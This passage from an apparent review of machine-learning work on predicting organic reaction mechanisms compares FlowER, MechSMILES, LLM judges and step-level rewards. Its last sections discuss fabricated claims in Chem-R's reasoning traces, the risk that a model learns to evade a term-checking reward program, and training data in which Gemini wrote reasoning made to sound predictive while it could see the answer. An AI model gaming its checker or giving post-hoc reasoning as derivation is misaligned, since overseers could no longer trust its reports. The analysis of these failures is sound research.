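| Wrong for one type of reaction in every notation, even with known reactants | missing chemical knowledge |
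| Same product whatever the conditions | a learned link between the reactants and their usual product |
| Right across new reactants, conditions and notations | a rule that carries over to new cases |

A model could have several weaknesses at once, so the three changes need to be made independently. The worked examples in oMeBench helped small models mainly with the kinds of reactions they had been shown, but that experiment did not vary conditions or notation separately.

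The researchers should also ask for a mechanism in every case, preferably in a separate prompt so that writing it can't affect the predicted product. They could then compare reactions for which the model writes a sound mechanism with equally difficult ones for which it writes a faulty one. If faulty mechanisms are a sign of pattern matching, the accuracy of the model's product predictions should fall more for the reactions with faulty mechanisms when the reactants or conditions change. If accuracy holds up equally well for both, the faults probably lie in how the model writes mechanisms and are weak evidence about how it predicts products.

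## Does training on the steps produce better answers?

Several groups have built models that must obey the rules of a mechanism, or have trained models on individual steps. Their results also test how much the steps matter. If a model needs sound steps to find the product, improving its steps should make its products more accurate, especially for difficult or unfamiliar reactions, where it has few similar examples to learn from. If it finds the product some other way, its steps should improve while its products stay about as accurate as before.

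### Counting the electrons

FlowER, the model that Joung and colleagues introduced in 2025, represents molecules with a bond–electron matrix instead of text. The matrix is a table with one row and one column for every atom. Diagonal entries count an atom's unshared electrons, and the other entries count the bonds between two atoms. Each pair of atoms has two such entries, so a single bond appears as a 1 in both, one for each of its electrons.

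When tert-butyl bromide loses its bromine, only four entries matter:

| Entry | Tert-butyl bromide | Carbocation and `[Br-]` | Carbanion and `[Br+]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared electrons on carbon | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Carbon–bromine bond, first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon–bromine bond, second entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unshared electrons on bromine | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

FlowER predicts changes to these entries, and the changes add up to zero by design. In the correct cleavage, they are −1, −1 and +2. The rows are also fixed, so no atom can appear or vanish.

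The last column is the reversed-polarity step, and it also totals 8. The matrix conserves electrons, but FlowER has to learn from its training data which atom should get the pair.

To predict a step, FlowER adds a little random noise to the reactants' matrix, moves the electrons in many small increments, and rounds the result to whole numbers without changing the total. Because of the noise, repeated runs can give different products, which FlowER ranks by how often they occur. Each result can be the starting point for the next step. Joung and colleagues trained FlowER on about 1.4 million steps, again inferred from patent reactions with expert-written rules.

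### Did conservation improve the answers?

They compared FlowER with Graph2SMILES, which they trained on the same steps but which writes its predictions as text.

| | FlowER | Graph2SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| Readable structures | about 95% | 68.9% |
| Heavy atoms, protons and electrons all conserved | always | 14.3% |
| Whole pathway right at the first attempt | 88.8% | 92.0% |

For the last row, each model chains its own steps, starting from the reactants. Joung and colleagues judge the result against outcomes recorded in patents, so the measure is close to a product score. The model that usually broke the conservation laws did slightly better on it.

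Presumably most of the violations are in Graph2SMILES's lower-ranked guesses, which would explain how both facts can be true when the correct steps all balance. FlowER does overtake Graph2SMILES when each model may keep two or more candidates at every step. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller, 2025) also quotes published results in which a larger version of FlowER reaches 92.5% at the first attempt.

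Other models show much the same pattern. Miller and colleagues trained Chemformer, another text-generating model, on FlowER's data. The right product was among its top five predictions 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.13% for the larger FlowER. *Flow Matching for Reaction Pathway Generation* introduces MolGEN, a model that avoids unbalanced predictions, and describes its product accuracy as "competitive".

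Miller and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of the conservation rule by adding it to a system that already worked. Five copies of Chemformer proposed products for single steps, and a program replaced any proposal that didn't balance with one from a second model, which works by choosing explicit arrows. The replacements barely changed how often the right product came first (81.7% with them, 81.6% without), but they raised how often it was among the first ten guesses from 91.5% to 95.1%.

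First-guess accuracy rose a little further, from 81.8% to 83.0%, when a program moved the products for which it could find mechanism arrows to the top of the list. Miller and colleagues tried this on only one split of the data. The model that chooses the arrows got 57.0% right on its own, compared with 80.0% for a single Chemformer.

All of these models learned from elementary steps, so the comparisons show what conservation adds, but not whether training on steps gives better answers than training on reactants and products alone. To test that, researchers would have to train the same network both ways on the same reactions and compare the predicted products.

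### Unfamiliar reactions

FlowER's best results come from settings with little training data. After training on 500 steps, it predicted about 35% of single steps correctly, while Graph2SMILES got almost none.

Joung and colleagues also tested FlowER on 12 types of reaction left out of its training. Its first-attempt pathway accuracy ranged from 0% to over 90%, and was highest for types whose steps resembled those of reactions it had been trained on. They then trained it further on 32 examples of each type, which brought accuracy above 80% for 11 of the 12. The exception was transamidation, which swaps the amine part of an amide for another amine. The training data contain many mixtures of amides and amines that don't react, so FlowER had probably learned to predict no reaction between them.

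By comparison, the network that Bradshaw and colleagues tested needed about a thousand Buchwald–Hartwig examples to get half of the products right. This difference would be expected if learning steps helps with new chemistry, since a new reaction is often a new arrangement of old steps. But the two models were tested on different reactions, and some of FlowER's 12 types are simple. Expert-written rules also generated the mechanisms for each type, so the test examples follow the same few patterns as the 32 training examples. Joung and colleagues gave the extra training only to FlowER, so it isn't clear how Graph2SMILES would have done with the same training.

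FlowER did much worse on reactions from real patents. Joung and colleagues tested it on 22,000 reactions from 2024 that classification software could not assign to a known type, and it reached the recorded product in 351 of them, or 1.6%. The low figure is partly due to their narrow search and to patent records, which often omit ingredients. Connor Coley, one of FlowER's developers, calls the system a "proof of concept" in MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions*.

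In one of the successes, a hydrazine and a diketone (a molecule with two carbonyl groups) combine to form two pyrazoles, five-membered rings with two neighbouring nitrogens. Once the researchers had added the acid and water missing from the record, FlowER found ten-step pathways to both. Because FlowER conserves atoms, every intermediate was complete and the researchers could calculate its energy. The calculation favoured the pyrazole that dominates in the laboratory by 8 to 2. Graph2SMILES also reached one of the two pyrazoles, but through steps that did not conserve atoms. Final-answer scoring would have given it credit for that product.

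### Balanced and still implausible

Miller and colleagues tested their combined system, in which every step balances, on 350 problems from a textbook. They gave the program the product and let it search for a complete route to it. It reached the product in 257 cases. Organic chemists judged 196 of those routes plausible, so 61 of the 257 correct products, or 24%, had an implausible route.

| Steps in the textbook mechanism | Product reached | Route plausible | Share plausible |
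|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 89 | 82 | 92% |
| 3 | 89 | 58 | 65% |
| 4 | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| 5 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 6 or 7 | 9 | 2 | 22% |

The most common faults the chemists listed were missing or misplaced proton transfers, followed by direct displacements at carbon atoms where such a step wouldn't happen. The system reached the product in 35 of 133 patent reactions, and the chemists accepted 21 of those routes. Conservation rules out the fifteenth carbon in the pyrrole route, but it still allows many other mistakes.

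Given only the product's molecular formula, the program found the right structure in 60.3% of the textbook problems. Chemistry students given the same information scored 62.3% after Miller and colleagues removed 61 answers that seemed to show little effort. Counting those answers as wrong would lower the students' score to 51%.

FlowER has weaknesses of its own. It occasionally gives an oxygen four bonds, because it learns valence rules from examples and its design doesn't enforce them. Its predictions also depend on how the researchers write a salt. In one test, a base had to remove a proton from a molecule so that the resulting carbanion could pick up a new carbon group. FlowER predicted that potassium carbonate would do this when the researchers entered it as separate ions, but predicted no reaction when they entered it as a single neutral unit.

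Joung and colleagues present this test as a sign that FlowER has learned textbook ideas about acids and bases. Among the 11 bases in their main comparison, those stronger than the threshold the reaction requires worked, and the weaker ones failed. In a wider test, sodium ethanethiolate failed even though it was strong enough. But the researchers had written that threshold into the training data, using one value for every molecule of this kind. FlowER had largely learned their rule, which is useful, but it hadn't inferred the principle from experimental results.

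### Writing the arrows

Neukomm and colleagues keep the text and change what the model writes. In their notation, MechSMILES, the model gives the molecules and the arrows, and a program works out what the arrows produce. The first two steps from tert-butyl bromide to tert-butanol would look like this:

`C[C:1](C)(C)[Br:2]|((1, 2), 2)`

`C[C+:1](C)C.[OH2:2]|(2, 1)`

The numbers after the colons label the atoms involved. In the first line, the bond between atoms 1 and 2 breaks and atom 2 takes both electrons. In the second, a lone pair on atom 2 forms a bond to atom 1. A third kind of arrow shows the electrons of an existing bond attacking another atom, as when a double bond picks up a proton.

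The model never writes the product of a step, so it cannot add an extra carbon, but it can still move the electrons the wrong way. Ending the first line with `1` instead of `2` would produce the carbanion, and the atoms and charges would still balance.

Neukomm and colleagues trained small language models on four tasks, each of which gives less information than the one before. These are the first-attempt results of their better network on two collections of mechanisms inferred from patents:

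| What the model receives besides the reactants | FlowER data, steps | FlowER data, whole pathways | mech-USPTO-31k, steps | mech-USPTO-31k, whole pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next intermediate | 99.7% | – | 96.6% | – |
| All final products, with amounts | 84.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 75.2% |
| Main product, with amounts of reactants | 84.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| Main product only | 83.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 73.3% |

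On the FlowER data, whole pathways score higher than single steps because a few very long mechanisms add many wrong steps to the step score, while each mechanism counts as only one failed pathway.

The rules alone don't explain these results. A second network using the same notation and program found only 68.2% of the FlowER pathways on the hardest task, 25 percentage points less than the first.

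Every task gives the model the product, so the scores can't show whether writing arrows helps it predict products. Neukomm and colleagues acknowledge this and call their system a "post-hoc rationalizer", meant to check reactions that other software has proposed. In one published synthesis, it found a mechanism for every reaction except the last. The researchers traced the failure to a badly formed chemical name in the original patent, which had probably led software to draw the wrong molecule. With the structure corrected, the model quickly found a mechanism.

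Failing to find a mechanism was useful evidence in that case, but finding one is weaker evidence because the search is given the product and can use any legal steps to reach it. The students who justified their steps by saying that the steps led to the product reasoned in much the same way.

The models also learned new reactions from few examples. After training on 40 hand-drawn mechanisms of each type, one model went from 0 to 3 correct out of 5 for ozonolysis, which splits a double bond with ozone, and from 1 to 4 out of 8 for Suzuki couplings. These results are encouraging, but not conclusive, because there were so few test reactions.

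### A language model as judge

Arrow rules allow far too many moves. Neukomm and colleagues count more than 1,000 at the start of a simple reduction, few of which make chemical sense. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) propose using a search program to generate the moves and a general language model to judge them. The model scores each move from 0 to 10, and the search follows the promising ones.

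The test of judging used 12 reactions with 82 moves in total. For each move, the model was given the reactants, the product and the correct moves so far. It then scored the correct next move and five legal alternatives, one at a time, and succeeded only if the correct move scored highest with no ties. Choosing at random would succeed 17% of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored from 42% on the hardest reaction to 100% on three simple ones, and identified about three quarters of all the moves. GPT-4o mini scored as low as 5% on one reaction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

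The test is easier than a real search because the model has to reject only five wrong moves instead of hundreds, and because it always continues from the correct position, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. The set of moves is also too coarse for some purposes. It splits every step into separate bond breakings and bond formings, so it can't distinguish SN1 from SN2 reactions. A chemist asking how tert-butyl bromide reacts with water would want to know whether the water attacks as the bromide leaves (SN2) or afterwards (SN1).

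Shao and colleagues' program, which rejects unbalanced steps, also helped GPT-6.2 Astra match more of FukuyamaBench's reference mechanisms. But the prompts included the products, so this result too shows improvement only in the mechanisms.

### Rewarding every step

Dang and colleagues trained a general language model, Qwen3-30B, to write better steps without a program to enforce them. They first had it imitate 3,650 worked mechanisms. Gemini had written the reasoning in these examples while able to see the complete mechanism, with instructions to sound as if it were predicting and to avoid phrases such as "as shown in the product".

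This stage alone lowered the number of exact pathway matches. The model got 59% of the checkpoints right but tended to write too many steps.

Dang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. The reward is an average over the *T* steps of the reference mechanism:

reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Each *s* is 1.0 if the model's molecule matches the reference, 0.1 if it is readable but different, and 0 if it is unreadable or missing. A badly formatted response gets a penalty instead. Counting only the main organic molecule at each step, the three routes to tert-butanol would earn:

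| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step-level reward | Reward for the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Cleavage left out | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Polarity reversed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1 |

The step-level reward separates the routes, although an impossible one can still earn two thirds of the maximum.

On FukuyamaBench, training changed the model's scores as follows:

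| Task | Set A, fundamental | Set B, around graduate level | Set C, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 1.7% → 8.9% | 2.9% → 4.8% | 2.2% → 5.3% |
| Route, product given | 1.3% → 10.3% | 0.0% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Route and product | 6.9% → 8.3% | 3.8% → 2.8% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
| Route and product, any of eight attempts | 9.0% → 15.4% | 4.6% → 3.8% | 0.9% → 0.0% |

The model clearly got better at single steps and at connecting a known product to its reactants. When it also had to find the product, it improved on the easiest set and got worse on the other two. Each change in the third row is about one problem, and the total falls from roughly 11 to 10 out of 319 problems, so there is no real change overall.

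If better steps led to better answers, the harder sets should have gained the most. Dang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the training data, which contain few of the pericyclic and radical reactions that these sets require. This explanation is reasonable, and Xu and Zhang's small models also improved mainly on the kinds of reactions they were trained on. If it is right, the model learned particular steps more than a general method for finding them. Gemini-3.0-Pro scored 22.3% on Set A without this training, so a stronger general model helped far more than the extra training did.

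The table can't settle whether the products improved, because a match requires both the product and the route to be right.

### What a reward for the answer can't see

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward for the final answer alone. Li and colleagues write the average reward under this kind of training as:

J(π) = E[r(A, y)]

Here π is the model, *A* its answer, *y* the correct answer and *r* the reward, and E means the average over many questions and attempts. The model also writes a reasoning trace, *T*, but the reward doesn't depend on *T*. Two models that give the same answers to each question at the same rates therefore get the same average reward, even if one reasons soundly and the other makes things up. The column of identical 1s in the tert-butanol table shows this.

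Under the formula, an answer-only reward can improve the reasoning only indirectly, by favouring sound statements if they make right answers more likely. This doesn't seem to have happened in the chemistry model Chem-R. About 22.1% of its claims about functional groups were fabricated before its developers applied an answer-only reward, and 22.6% afterwards.

Li and colleagues then continued Chem-R's training with a reward that depends on the trace:

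J(π) = E[r(A, y) + λ r(T)]

The second term scores the trace, and λ sets how much it counts. In practice they went further and gave no reward for a right answer if their checking program found a fabricated group in the reasoning. They also gave a small bonus for naming groups that were present, up to a limit of five, so that the model wouldn't avoid errors by naming none.

Fabricated claims fell to 4.3%, with no measurable loss in task scores. The scores didn't clearly rise either, which fits the earlier finding that changing Chem-R's remarks about functional groups hardly affects its answers. Correcting statements the model barely uses should make its reasoning more truthful but leave its answers about the same.

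The same program supplied the reward and measured the improvement. It recognises a fixed list of terms, so the model could have learned to phrase false claims in ways the program misses. Li and colleagues also did only one training run, and they did not train a second copy on answers alone for the same length of time.

Another problem, which they point out themselves, is that the share of responses with the complete answer already in the reasoning rose from 14% to 22%. If the model writes out a structure early, it can describe the groups it has just drawn, and the program will find them in that structure. The description would be accurate but would come after the answer it seems to support.
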